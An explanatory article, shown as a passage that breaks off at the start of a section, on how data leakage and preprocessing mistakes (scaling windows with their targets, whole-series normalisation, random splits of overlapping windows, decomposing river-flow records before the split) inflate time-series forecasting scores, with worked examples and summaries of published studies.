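# How data leakage and preprocessing errors inflate time-series forecasting results

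## How forecast errors are measured and how low they can go

A time series is a sequence of values in order of time, such as the hourly load on a power grid or the weekly count of hospital admissions. Forecasting means estimating later values from earlier ones. To compare forecasting methods without waiting for new data, researchers set aside the latest part of a recorded series, forecast it from the earlier part, and measure how far the forecasts are from the actual values. They then publish the average error.

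The error measured on held-out data is meaningful only if the forecasts used no information from that data. Data leakage occurs when a step in data preparation carries later values back into the model or its input, which makes the published error lower than users of the method will see in practice. Some leaks cut the error by a per cent or two, while others produce scores that no forecaster could reach without leakage. To recognise such scores, readers need to know how the error is calculated and how low it can go without leakage.

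### From raw values to a published score

The ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature) datasets, a standard benchmark for long-range forecasting, consist of series such as twenty months of hourly temperature readings from an electricity transformer. *LagNet* (2026), which proposes a new forecasting model, describes the procedure that most papers on these data follow.

Researchers first split the data chronologically. They fit the model on the first twelve months (the training data), choose between versions of it on the next four (the validation data), and should score the chosen version only once, at the end, on the last four (the test data). With thirty-day months, that makes 8,640 hourly values for training and 2,880 each for validation and testing.

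Researchers then normalise the data by subtracting a mean from every value and dividing by a standard deviation, so that series on different scales become comparable. They calculate both constants from the training months alone. If those months have a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 8, a test reading of 28 degrees becomes 1.0. Some models normalise a second time, within each input. *FreqLite* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts the mean of the model's current input, divides by its standard deviation and reverses the operation on the forecast. This is legitimate because these statistics come entirely from past values.

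Next the researchers cut the series into overlapping windows, each starting an hour after the previous one. Each window has a lookback window, the stretch of past values that the model receives (say 96 hours), and a horizon, the stretch it must predict (say the next 96). "Horizon" also means the distance of a single prediction, as in "at a horizon of two hours". The boundary between the two stretches is the forecast origin, the moment when the forecast is made. The earliest test windows take their lookback from the end of the validation months. This isn't leakage, because those hours have already happened by the forecast origin. The hours to be predicted all fall within the test months, so this example has 2,880 − 96 + 1 = 2,785 test windows, with 96 predictions in each.

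The last step is to square each error and average the squares over all windows, steps of the horizon and variables. In *FreqLite*, Baig and Gillani report an average of 0.3244 across the standard benchmarks for their model and 0.3587 for PatchTST, a larger neural network, a gap of about ten per cent. Papers rank methods by gaps of this size, so a leak that lowers one model's error by a few hundredths can reverse a ranking without making any score look odd.

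### Three versions of the same error

The average of the squared differences between outcome y and forecast ŷ is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (y(i) − ŷ(i))²

Its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the series itself. Neither figure means much until one knows how much the series varies, and so many authors divide by the variance, as Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, do when they compare datasets:

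normalised MSE = MSE / Var(y)

A forecaster who always predicts the mean scores 1 on this measure, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. R-squared turns the scale round:

R² = 1 − Σ (y(i) − ŷ(i))² / Σ (y(i) − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the outcomes in the test set. If the variance in the normalised MSE also comes from the test set, R² is one minus the normalised MSE. Always predicting ȳ gives an R² of 0, and a worse forecast gives a negative R².

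Benchmark tables usually report MSE on standardised data. This resembles a normalised MSE, except that the divisor is the variance of the training months rather than the test months. If the test months have half the training variance, even a constant forecast at their mean scores 0.5. A low MSE in such a table may therefore reflect an easy test period rather than leakage or a preprocessing error.

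### What counts as leakage

Every input to a forecast must be available at the forecast origin. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), a tutorial on evaluation mistakes in machine-learning papers, extends this rule to model fitting, which must also exclude data that would be unavailable when the model is in use. The rule permits facts about the future that are already known at the forecast origin, such as the date of a public holiday.

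*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available, and most later definitions derive from this one. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes explicit that what is legitimate depends on when the prediction is made, so the same column of data can be legitimate in one forecast and a leak in another. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a firm that builds a model to predict tomorrow from summary statistics of all of today. Those statistics are complete only at midnight, and the staff who need the forecast work from nine to five, so by the time they can use the one-day-ahead forecast, it is a forecast of the same day.

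The damage depends on how much of the target a model can recover from the leaked information. In target leakage the input contains the value to be predicted, or encodes it. Suppose a researcher smooths the transformer series with a centred three-hour average, m(t), the mean of y(t−1), y(t) and y(t+1), and supplies both the smoothed and the raw values up to the origin t. Then

y(t+1) = 3m(t) − y(t) − y(t−1)

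and the simplest linear model can find those three weights. Its error one hour ahead falls to zero. Compare a researcher who computes the normalising mean over all twenty months. That too breaks the rule, but each test value is one of 14,400 in the average, and the model can recover next to nothing about any one of them. The remedy for the smoothed series is causal preprocessing, in which each transformed value depends only on data up to that time. An average over the latest three hours would do.

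A chronological split does not prevent the error with the centred average, because the smoothing happens before the split. A chronological split is also not always necessary. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, researchers can assign windows to training and testing at random and still get a fair estimate if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time), the model uses only a fixed number of past values, and its errors are not correlated with one another. Few of the series in applied papers meet these conditions.

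Hewamalage and colleagues argue that leakage is easier to commit in forecasting than in classification. Someone who classifies X-ray images can set aside the test images and their labels until the end. In forecasting, the labels are later values of the same series that supplies the inputs, so an outcome at one forecast origin legitimately becomes an input at the next. Forecasters often also refit the model as the origin moves forward, so that test data join the training set by design. This scheme, called rolling-origin evaluation, makes the training code hard to separate from the evaluation code, and outsiders checking the result mostly have to trust the implementation.

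Preprocessing can also leak information from the test data, because smoothing, decomposition and normalisation are easiest to run once over the whole series. Training on many series together can cause leakage too. If their dates do not line up, the training portion of one series can cover a recession or an epidemic that falls in the test portion of another. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this a small problem in ordinary applications, where the series usually share a calendar, but a real one in forecasting competitions such as M3 and M4, where they do not.

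### Errors in the scoring

Some inflated results come from scoring errors rather than leakage, for example when the researchers' code leaves out part of the test set. Researchers can fix a scoring error by rescoring the same forecasts correctly, but fixing a leak requires new inputs and usually refitting the model.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, describe two such errors in papers that predict the next day's close of the S&P 500 share index. Some researchers smooth the closing prices and then measure the error against the smoothed series, which nobody can trade. By the estimate of Sitaula and Opitz, this takes 10 to 20 index points off the RMSE. Others train the same network ten to thirty times from different random starting points and publish the best run, which takes off another 1 to 3. Together the two habits can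 turn an honest RMSE of about 55 points into a published 34. (If the smoothed prices also serve as inputs, the study has a leak as well, for the reason that the three-hour average showed.)

### The error floor

Diebold and Kilian state in *Measuring Predictability*, a 2001 working paper, that even an optimal forecast will usually have an expected loss above zero, so poor accuracy need not mean that the forecaster failed. The error floor is the lowest expected error that anyone could reach with the information available when the forecast is made. For squared error, the conditional mean reaches this floor. It is the average of all the outcomes that could follow the observed past, weighted by their probabilities.

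An artificial series allows an exact calculation. Let each value be four-fifths of the one before plus fresh noise:

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + e(t)

The noise e(t) has mean zero and variance 1, and it is independent of all earlier values. The variance of the series, V, is the same at every step, so V = 0.64V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.36, or about 2.78.

A forecaster who knows this equation exactly, and knows y(t), can do no better than predict 0.8 y(t) for the next step. The error is e(t+1), with variance 1. The lowest normalised MSE is therefore 1/2.78 = 0.36. For two steps ahead, substitute the equation into itself:

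y(t+2) = 0.64 y(t) + 0.8 e(t+1) + e(t+2)

The best forecast is 0.64 y(t), and both noise terms remain as error. Their combined variance is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, or 0.59 after division by V.

The persistence forecast, a simple baseline, repeats the last observed value. Its one-step-ahead error is −0.2 y(t) + e(t+1), so its MSE is 0.04 × 2.78 + 1 = 1.11. The same calculation works for longer horizons.

| Steps ahead | Lowest MSE | Lowest normalised MSE | Highest R² | MSE of persistence | Normalised MSE of persistence |
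|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 3.28 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 2.70 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 4.62 | 1.66 |

Suppose a paper reports a one-step normalised MSE of 0.05 on this series. That corresponds to an MSE of 0.14, so the model would have had to predict 86 per cent of the variance of noise that is, by construction, unrelated to the past. Luck can't explain this result, because on a thousand test points chance moves the ideal forecaster's score by only a few hundredths in either direction. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) argues that added complexity helps a model only while its error is still above the floor, so a better architecture can't explain the result either. If the scoring is sound, some information from after the origin must have reached the model.

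The table also shows why a score should be reported with its forecast horizon. For this series, an R² of 0.5 is unremarkable one step ahead but impossible two steps ahead. When errors are averaged over 96 steps, as in the transformer example, the lowest possible error is 0.98. A paper reporting an average error of 0.80 would deserve the same suspicion as one reporting 0.05 for a single step.

Feng and colleagues define the ceiling on predictability as one minus the lowest achievable MSE divided by the variance. They acknowledge that nobody can compute it for real data, because the distribution of futures given the past is unknown, so they instead estimate how much of the future a linear method could explain from the lookback window. A nonlinear model, or one that has learned from other series, can legitimately beat that estimate. The lowest achievable error also depends on what information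 the forecaster has. It is lower for a river forecaster who has rain-gauge readings than for one who has only past flows. Estimates can still give a sense of scale. Diebold and Kilian put the predictability of US private investment, relative to a forecast ten years ahead, at close to 80 per cent one quarter out and only 20 per cent one year out. Referees who suspect that a paper's reported error is impossibly low have to rely on approximations like these.

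### Near-perfect scores without leakage

With a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.8, the artificial series becomes a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus noise. Its changes are unpredictable, so persistence is the best possible forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series and obtained an RMSE of 0.96 for persistence, compared with 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest.

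Yet persistence has an R² close to 1 on a random walk. Its error at each step still has variance 1, but the series strays further from its own mean as the test period gets longer. Over n steps, the expected variance around that mean is about n/6, so persistence gets an R² of roughly 0.94 on a test set of 100 points and roughly 0.994 on one of 1,000, although the forecasts are no better. R² is high because it compares the forecasts with predicting the test-period mean at every step, which is a very poor forecast for a random walk.

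Share prices behave much like this. Sitaula and Opitz split their S&P 500 data chronologically, computed the scaling constants from the training years only, and tested on about 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. Persistence had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual closes, which squares to 0.995, about what the n/6 arithmetic gives for a pure random walk of that length. Its RMSE was 53.16 points on an index that rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000. All five linear models did slightly worse, with RMSEs of 54.63 to 55.19, even though they were also given volatility, interest rates, unemployment and other indicators. On a chart, any of these forecasts would almost overlap the actual closes. An R² of 0.99 on a price series is therefore not evidence of either leakage or skill.

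Comparing a method with persistence is useful because published methods sometimes do not beat it. Hewamalage and colleagues tested persistence on a set of daily exchange rates that many neural-network papers use as a benchmark. Autoformer, a much-cited model from 2021, had a published MSE of 0.197 at a horizon of 96 days and 1.447 at 720 days. Persistence, which repeats the last exchange rate, had an MSE of 0.078 and 0.817. FiLM, a later model, had a published MSE of 0.727 at 720 days, which would beat persistence, but Hewamalage and colleagues got between 1.100 and 1.491 when they reran its code five times.

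They also tested a deliberate leak on a random walk. Their method splits the series into slow and fast components by empirical mode decomposition, forecasts each component separately and adds up the results. In the leak-free version, they repeated the decomposition at each of 50 origins, using only the data up to that point. In the leaky version, they decomposed the whole series once, so the slow components contained information about later values. Over 20-step horizons, persistence, which is the theoretically best forecast for a random walk, had an RMSE of 3.46. The leak-free version had an RMSE of 5.65 and the leaky version 3.12. The leaky version's margin over persistence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). The leak cut the method's MSE by about 70 per cent, but a reader given only the final score would have seen a model slightly ahead of a strong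 baseline.

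## Scaling and windowing that put the answer in the input

Nearly every forecasting study normalises its data and cuts it into windows. Three different mistakes at these steps are often called "preprocessing leakage". The first is scaling each window with a mean that includes the target, which can reduce the forecast error to exactly zero. The second is scaling the whole series with constants that include the test period, which usually changes the results almost not at all. The third is cutting overlapping windows and then assigning them at random to training and testing. Its effect depends on how well the model memorises and how far ahead it forecasts.

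### Scaling a window together with its target

Suppose a researcher cuts a series into windows of four values, three inputs and a target, and one window reads 10, 12, 11 and 19. The researcher normalises the window before separating the target from the inputs. The mean of all four values is 13, so the centred inputs are −3, −1 and −2, and the centred target is 6. Deviations from a mean always sum to zero, so the target has to be minus the sum of the inputs:

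−(−3 − 1 − 2) = 6

The same holds for any window with inputs x(1) to x(L), target y and overall mean m:

Σ (x(i) − m) + (y − m) = 0, and so y − m = −Σ (x(i) − m)

A linear model that gives every input a weight of −1 satisfies this equation in every window of every series, including pure noise. Ordinary regression finds those weights from a handful of examples. A chronological split doesn't prevent this, because the equation also holds inside each test window. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't prevent it either, because that multiplies both sides by the same factor.

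The error comes from the order of two lines of code. If the researcher separates the target first and takes the mean of the inputs alone, which is 11, the centred inputs are −1, 1 and 0 and the centred target is 8. The inputs now sum to zero in every window, so their sum carries no information about the target. This is the legitimate per-window method that Baig and Gillani describe, and the only one available in live use, because tomorrow's value is not yet known. Given inputs scaled this way, the leaky model always forecasts zero, which converts back to the mean of the lookback window.

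With a longer horizon, the equation determines only the sum of the values to be predicted. For pure noise, knowing the sum of H values removes 1/H of the squared error, which is all of it at one step, half at two, and about one per cent at 96. The sum helps much more with a random walk, because successive values lie close together and their average shows roughly where most of the path lies. Over a long horizon, persistence has an average MSE of about H/2 times the noise variance. A forecaster who also knows the average of the coming values can reduce this to about H/10 times the noise variance, a cut of 80 per cent.

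Other scalings also leak the target. Dividing by the window's standard deviation adds a second equation, because the squares of the scaled values must sum to the number of values in the window. With two steps to predict, the two equations determine both values but not their order. Min-max scaling, which maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, turns the example into inputs of 0, 0.22 and 0.11 and a target of 1. The target can be inferred from the inputs because one value in the window must be 1 and none of the inputs is.

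Nobody appears to have traced a published forecasting result to this error. The nearest documented case comes from early classification, which assigns a recording to a class before all of it has arrived. In *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) point out that almost all papers in that field used benchmark recordings already normalised over their full length, so the start of each recording was scaled by constants calculated partly from later data.

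Wu and colleagues tested six published algorithms on one such benchmark, GunPoint, which tracks the position of an actor's hand over 150 values. They moved each test recording up or down by a random amount between −1 and 1, roughly the effect of tilting the camera by 1.9 degrees. The best algorithm's accuracy fell from 95.3 to 58.7 per cent, and the other five lost between 18 and 32 percentage points. The algorithms evidently depend on scaling that no one could do on live data. It is less clear how much of the original 95.3 per cent came from information about the future, because a classifier that had only learned to expect values at a certain level would fail in the same way.

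A later survey and benchmark, *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), accepts that normalisation can leak information about later values. For example, if a recording's overall variance is fixed at 1 and it begins with little variation, it must vary more later. But in the survey's experiments, the overall results were the same for normalised and unnormalised data.

The same equation causes trouble in training time series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many series and then apply to new ones without fitting. To save computation, developers often train on many forecast origins within one long window, so a value serves as a target for one origin and as an input for the next. *FlowState* (2025), which introduces such a model, explains that normalising the whole window at once makes its average zero, so when the values so far average less than zero, the model learns to predict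 positive ones. FlowState instead normalises each value using the mean and standard deviation up to that point. Developers can also take the normalisation constants from an early part of the series, but *Tiny-TSM* (2025) notes that this loses some of the training signal.

Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, measured the effect by training a transformer with 300 million parameters under several scaling schemes. Whole-window scaling gave the lowest training loss, but two schemes without the leak gave the best forecasts on about 115,000 test signals. One took its constants from the first eight segments of the window, and the other used running statistics plus a transformation that dampens outliers. The models received only past values at test time, so the leak could not inflate the test score and, if anything, led the model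 to learn a shortcut in training that was useless in testing.

### Scaling the whole series

Now suppose the researcher computes one mean, a, and one standard deviation, b, over all twenty months of the transformer readings, and splits the data afterwards. Besides giving each test value next to no weight, these constants are the same for every value in the series, which limits the damage further. Take a linear forecast:

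ŷ = c + Σ w(i) x(i)

Replacing every value v by (v − a)/b changes the intercept c but not the weights. Ordinary least squares therefore gives exactly the same forecasts in degrees whatever a and b are. So does a decision tree, which splits the data by the order of the values. A neural network can react to the scale, because its training steps and its penalties on large weights depend on it, but there is no general reason why the reaction should favour the test data. (Smoothing or decomposing the whole series is far more dangerous, as the centred three-hour average showed.)

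Experiments on classification support this reasoning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used paired tests on 2,047 datasets to compare scaling with the full data and scaling with the training data alone. The average difference in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.000 to three decimal places for both logistic regression and random forests. It reached 0.005 only when the datasets were cut to 50 rows. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found that scaling with the full data changed scores by an average of −0.008 percentage points on eight datasets, while copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set raised them by 1.52 points.

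Both experiments used tables of independent rows with random splits, so the training and test data had similar means and spreads. In time series, the mean or spread often changes between the training and test periods. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, illustrate normalisation leakage with a case where the full-data mean differs clearly from the training mean, as it will in any series with a trend or a shift in level.

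The damage may then show up in the score, even if the forecasts don't change at all. Let the transformer readings have a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 8 for sixteen months, and let the last four months, the test period, run ten degrees warmer with the same spread. The variance of the whole series is

64 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 10² = 80

whereas the training variance is 64. A researcher who standardises with the full series therefore divides the squared errors by 80 instead of 64, and reports an MSE a fifth lower for identical forecasts. That is twice the ten per cent gap between FreqLite and PatchTST. The ranking survives if every model in the comparison uses the same constants, but not if the researcher copies competitors' scores from papers that scaled with training data only.

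Min-max scaling is more vulnerable to leakage because its constants are the minimum and maximum values, and a single test reading can set one of them. Suppose the training readings run from 0 to 40 degrees, the test period peaks at 60, and the network's last layer can only output numbers between 0 and 1. If the constants come from the training data, the network cannot forecast above 40 degrees and misses the peak. If they come from the full series, it can reach 60, so the test hides an error that the model would make in use. Apicella and colleagues do not consider it leakage when the limits are known in advance, as with image pixels that run from 0 to 255.

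*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) describes a simple check for min-max constants taken from the wrong data. The tester adds a large number, a few times the training maximum, to every value in the validation data and runs the forecaster again. If the code takes its minimum and maximum from the validation data, scaling cancels the shift and the forecast does not change. If the code uses the training constants, the network receives very different inputs and the forecast should change.

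### Overlapping windows in a random split

Windows that start one step apart share all but one point, or 191 of 192 hours in the transformer example. Suppose a researcher cuts all the windows first and then randomly assigns 80 per cent of them to training. Each immediate neighbour of a test window has a 20 per cent chance of being left out of training, so the chance that both are left out is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. There is therefore a 96 per cent chance that at least one neighbour is in training, and its horizon contains 95 of the 96 values the model has to predict.

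Here the answer leaks through the training labels, not through the test input as it does when a window is scaled with its own target. A model benefits only if it has memorised those labels and can match the test input to a near-copy in the training set. Flexible models do this better. When Sharma copied test rows into the training set, AUC rose by 2.55 percentage points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression.

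The size of the leak also depends on the forecast horizon. In a one-step forecast made at time t, the target is y(t+1) and the next window's label is y(t+2). On a random walk, a model that recalled y(t+2) perfectly could interpolate between it and the last input, which would halve the MSE of persistence. At 96 steps, perfect recall of the next window's labels would reveal nearly all the target values.

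This fits the conditions under which Hewamalage and colleagues accept random assignment, which include uncorrelated model errors. A good one-step model can meet that condition, but even the best possible two-step model can't. In the artificial series with a coefficient of 0.8, the best two-step model's error is 0.8 e(t+1) + e(t+2) from origin t and 0.8 e(t+2) + e(t+3) from the next origin. Both contain e(t+2), so a training label reveals part of the noise in a test label.

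*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured the effect of overlap on sensor data, again in classification. It used windows of 700 readings, so consecutive windows overlap by 99.86 per cent at a step of one. Under a random split, widening the step from 2 to 20 lowered precision, averaged over the classes, by a median of 0.042. Widening it to 100 lowered precision by 0.256, although only 14 matched pairs of runs support that figure. Part of that loss may not be due to leakage, because a step of 100 also leaves the model with a fiftieth as many windows to learn from as a step of 2. The study now reports the overlap next to every random-split result and treats such results as an upper bound.

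The remedy is to split the data before windowing. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a paper on machine faults, cuts the raw signal into contiguous chunks, assigns whole chunks to training or testing, and then makes windows inside each chunk. This removes the overlap, but in forecasting the training chunks must also come before the test chunks, or the model still trains on future data. Once the split is chronological, cutting the windows first does little harm. With a 96-hour horizon, only the last 95 of roughly 8,400 training windows have labels that run past the boundary, and the researcher can drop them.

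### The LSTM experiment

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested the order of windowing and splitting directly on a forecasting task. They used one dataset, 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017, and one model, a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward). In the leaky version they cut the windows from the full series and then split them. In the clean version they split the series and cut windows inside each part. They repeated each setup ten times and compared the errors with a measure they call RMSE Gain:

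RMSE Gain = 100 × (RMSE clean − RMSE leaky) / RMSE clean

A positive value means that the leak made the model look better. The study compared a two-way split (80 per cent training, 20 per cent test), a three-way split (70 per cent training, 10 per cent validation, 20 per cent test) and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set while the model trains on the other nine. It also varied the lookback window and the "lag step", which it treats as the forecasting horizon.

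| Lookback (days) | Lag step (days) | Gain, two-way | Gain, three-way | Gain, ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.15% | 4.60% | 4.81% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.27% | 2.75% | 7.17% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16% | 1.93% | 3.68% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.46% | 1.64% | 19.29% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56% | 4.97% | 20.51% |

The gains under the two-way and three-way splits all stay below five per cent, as expected, because both splits are chronological and leave very little to leak. Under ten-fold cross-validation, the gain reaches 20.5 per cent at a lag of three days, equivalent to a cut of about 37 per cent in MSE. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that longer lags and smaller lookback windows make leakage worse. The lag results fit this conclusion under ten-fold cross-validation, but the window results fit it only under the three-way split. Under ten-fold cross-validation, the gain is largest for the middle window size.

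Overlap probably did not cause most of the 20.5 per cent. The methods section specifies folds of consecutive windows, without shuffling. At a lag of three, a lookback and its target span 13 days, so in a test fold of about 145 windows, only the 12 at each end share any days with a training window. If the leak eliminated the error on all 24, and errors were otherwise spread evenly, RMSE would fall by about nine per cent. The discussion section gives shuffled cross-validation as the cause, which would extend the overlap to nearly every test window, but this contradicts the methods section.

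Other differences between the versions could explain the rest. The clean version cuts its windows inside each fold, so it can't forecast the first days of the fold, and the two versions are scored on slightly different days. Chance may also contribute, since the clean ten-fold RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs at a lag of two, against 0.05 at a lag of one. The leaky RMSE was also lower at two days ahead (1.68) than at one (1.86), though error should rise when forecasting further ahead.

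Even in the clean ten-fold version, the network trains on days after the test days in nine of the ten folds, so its score doesn't show how well it would forecast using only past data. Both versions share this flaw, so comparing them doesn't measure whatever the model gains from training on later days. An earlier round of runs gives a closer estimate of the effect of random assignment. With 50 passes through the training data, the ten-fold RMSE was 1.67 for runs listed as random and 1.85 for runs listed as sequential, a difference of about ten per cent.

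The experiment used one temperature series and one small network, so it can't establish how large the effect is elsewhere or how many published results it has affected. Albelali and Ahmed call for tests on other architectures and on data from energy, finance and medicine. Even their largest gain raises R², measured against the variance of the whole series, from about 0.85 to 0.90, which is well short of a near-perfect score.

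## Streamflow forecasts made from signals decomposed before the split

Many river flow forecasters decompose the flow series into several components, each as long as the original, and train a model on those. If they calculate the components from the full record before dividing it into training and test periods, every past value of a component can depend on later flows. A model can then be used to recover tomorrow's flow from today's input. By contrast, scaling a whole series with one mean and one standard deviation usually does little harm.

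### Why hydrologists decompose river flow

River flow changes on several time scales at once. A storm can raise it for days, a wet season can raise it for months, and a run of dry years can lower it for even longer. In *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework*, a doctoral thesis on water forecasting, Quilty (2018) explains that standard regression models and neural networks have trouble with this mix of time scales, and that separating the signal into fast and slow components has often improved accuracy in published studies. Some researchers give all the components to a single model that predicts the flow. Others train a separate model to forecast each component and add up the forecasts.

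The most popular method is the discrete wavelet transform. Quilty estimates that 191 of about 210 papers on wavelet forecasting in hydrology from 2003 to 2018 used it. The transform runs two short filters along the series, one that picks out rapid changes and one that keeps the smooth remainder, then repeats the process on the remainder.

Empirical mode decomposition draws one curve through the local peaks of the series and another through the troughs, instead of using fixed filters. It subtracts the average of the two curves and repeats both steps until only the fastest oscillation is left. It then removes that oscillation from the series and starts again on the rest. Singular spectrum analysis cuts the series into overlapping windows and finds the patterns that account for most of the variation across them. It turns each pattern back into a series by averaging, for each date, over all the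 windows that contain that date. Variational mode decomposition searches for all the components at once, each in its own narrow frequency band, so that together they reproduce the series.

In their usual form, all four methods calculate a component's value on a date from data before and after it. This suits a study of the last century's droughts, where the later data are available, but a forecaster has only the data up to the forecast origin.

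### How a component can contain the next value

The simplest case is again a centred three-point average, like the one that revealed the next transformer reading. Suppose a river flowed at 4 cubic metres per second yesterday and 7 today, and today's average, calculated from the full record, is 8. Tomorrow's flow is then exactly

3 × 8 − 7 − 4 = 13

A trailing average covers today and the two days before it. If the flow two days ago was 1, the trailing average is 4, and the same subtraction gives 3 × 4 − 7 − 4 = 1, which is the flow from two days ago that the forecaster already has.

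A wider centred average leaks flows from further ahead. With a five-day average, yesterday's value covers days t−3 to t+1, so subtracting the four known flows from five times that value gives tomorrow's flow. Today's average then gives the flow for the day after. In general, a centred average with k values on each side reveals the next k flows exactly if the lookback window holds at least 2k past flows and the averages for the same dates.

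Wavelet decomposition leaks future flows in much the same way. The simplest wavelet, the Haar, groups the days into pairs at its first level. Its slow component is the mean of the pair, and its fast component is each day's deviation from that mean. If today's flow of 7 and tomorrow's of 13 form a pair, today's slow component is 10 and its fast component is −3, so tomorrow's flow is 7 − 2 × (−3) = 13. On the second day of a pair, the components contain nothing about the day after. A model flexible enough to distinguish the first day of a pair from the second can therefore get every other forecast exactly right.

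Longer filters use more future values. Quilty gives the example of a wavelet with four filter coefficients applied to a series of 32 values. At the first level of the standard transform, the fast component at position 16 depends on the values at positions 14 to 19, three of which are in the future. In singular spectrum analysis with a 12-month window, the windows that contain a given month extend up to 11 months past it. Variational mode decomposition fits the whole record at once, so any value can affect the components at any other point in the record.

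In all these cases, the leak comes from how each value is divided between the components. The components add up to the original series, which the model may use up to the forecast origin. In the Haar example, 10 and −3 add up to today's flow of 7, and only the split between them depends on tomorrow's flow.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by splitting the record first, then decomposing the training and test parts separately. This keeps test data out of training, but the components at a given time step in the test part are still computed from later test values. Quilty describes the practice as a common misunderstanding in wavelet papers.

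### Boundary effects

At the end of a record, a two-sided method has no later values to use, so the software has to fill them in. Wavelet programs often treat the series as if it repeats, so in a record from 1953 to 1998, January 1953 would follow December 1998. Other programs mirror or extrapolate the last stretch. The resulting distortion near the end of the series is called a boundary effect.

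In *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*, Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020) show how much one new observation can change a decomposition's earlier output. They ran variational mode decomposition on monthly flows at Huaxian, a station on the Wei River in China, from January 1953 to December 2018, first on the initial 791 months and then on all 792. The first component should have been the same over the shared 791 months. It was nearly the same in the interior but completely different near the end. Wavelets, singular spectrum analysis and a noise-assisted version of empirical mode decomposition also changed their earlier output when new data were added.

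In live use, the most recent component values are always distorted, and these values usually matter most for the next forecast. Calculating the components from the full record gives the model information about the future and limits the distortion to the last few steps of the test, even though this distortion affects every real forecast.

For wavelets, the number of affected values follows from the number of levels, J, and the length of the filter, L:

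affected values = (2^J − 1)(L − 1) + 1

Quilty applies this formula to a published forecast of monthly precipitation that used three levels and a filter of 102 coefficients. The formula gives 7 × 101 + 1 = 708 affected values, but the record had only about 350 months, so boundary effects reached every value in the training and test periods. The paper reported coefficients of determination of 0.935 in training and 0.890 in testing. These scores are hard to interpret because the components contained future data as well as distortion.

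### The critiques of 2015 to 2019

Zhang and colleagues (2015) exposed the error by running the same models in "hindcast" experiments, where the decomposition included the validation period, and in "forecast" experiments, where it did not. According to a summary by Zuo and colleagues, Zhang's group tested wavelets, empirical mode decomposition and singular spectrum analysis with linear time-series models and neural networks, and concluded that decomposition might not suit practical streamflow forecasting.

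Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, supported the point with a mathematical derivation and two comparative experiments. They showed that both methods calculate past components from future values, and concluded that the usual way of building these hybrid models was incorrect. Quilty found that the errors in one of their tests, on monthly rainfall, were similar to his own.

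The most detailed before-and-after scores come from a chapter of Quilty's thesis, also published as the journal article *Addressing the incorrect usage of wavelet-based hydrological and water resources forecasting models* (Quilty and Adamowski, 2018). The series is Montreal's daily water demand rather than streamflow, with 949 days for validation. The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, hydrologists' name for R².

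| One-day-ahead forecast, Montreal | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.844 |
| Best model without decomposition | 0.894 |
| Best model with causal wavelets | 0.916 |
| Same model and filter, wavelet components containing future data | 0.940 |

The leak cut the MSE by about 29 per cent compared with the causal version, since the MSE is proportional to one minus the efficiency. Few referees would question an efficiency of 0.940. But the plot of the errors shows that the leaky model made almost no error for most of the validation period, then failed completely in the last stretch, where the decomposition had no real future values left to use. The published 0.940 is an average over both parts. Quilty notes that the efficiency comes close to 1 without the failed forecasts. Someone using the model live would get only forecasts like the failed ones.

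Fang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the applicability of different sampling techniques*, compared decomposing the full record once with a stepwise procedure that repeats the decomposition as each new observation arrives. They used data from four river gauging stations in China and Canada. They concluded that models built from a single decomposition were not convincing as forecasting tools, whether the components came from wavelets, empirical mode decomposition or variational mode decomposition. But they disagreed with the pessimistic reading of the earlier work, because wavelets and variational mode decomposition still improved the forecasts under the stepwise procedure.

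### Leaked and causal components on six datasets

The hydrologists' tests used different models, places and scores, so the size of the leak is hard to compare across methods. *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction* (Jiang, Wu and Chen, 2024) reports a more uniform experiment on six series: wave height off the US east coast, wind speed at a buoy, humidity at a German power plant, daily solar irradiation in Spain, and simulated air pressure and temperature. Each series had between 9,952 and 228,526 values, and the first three-quarters were used for training.

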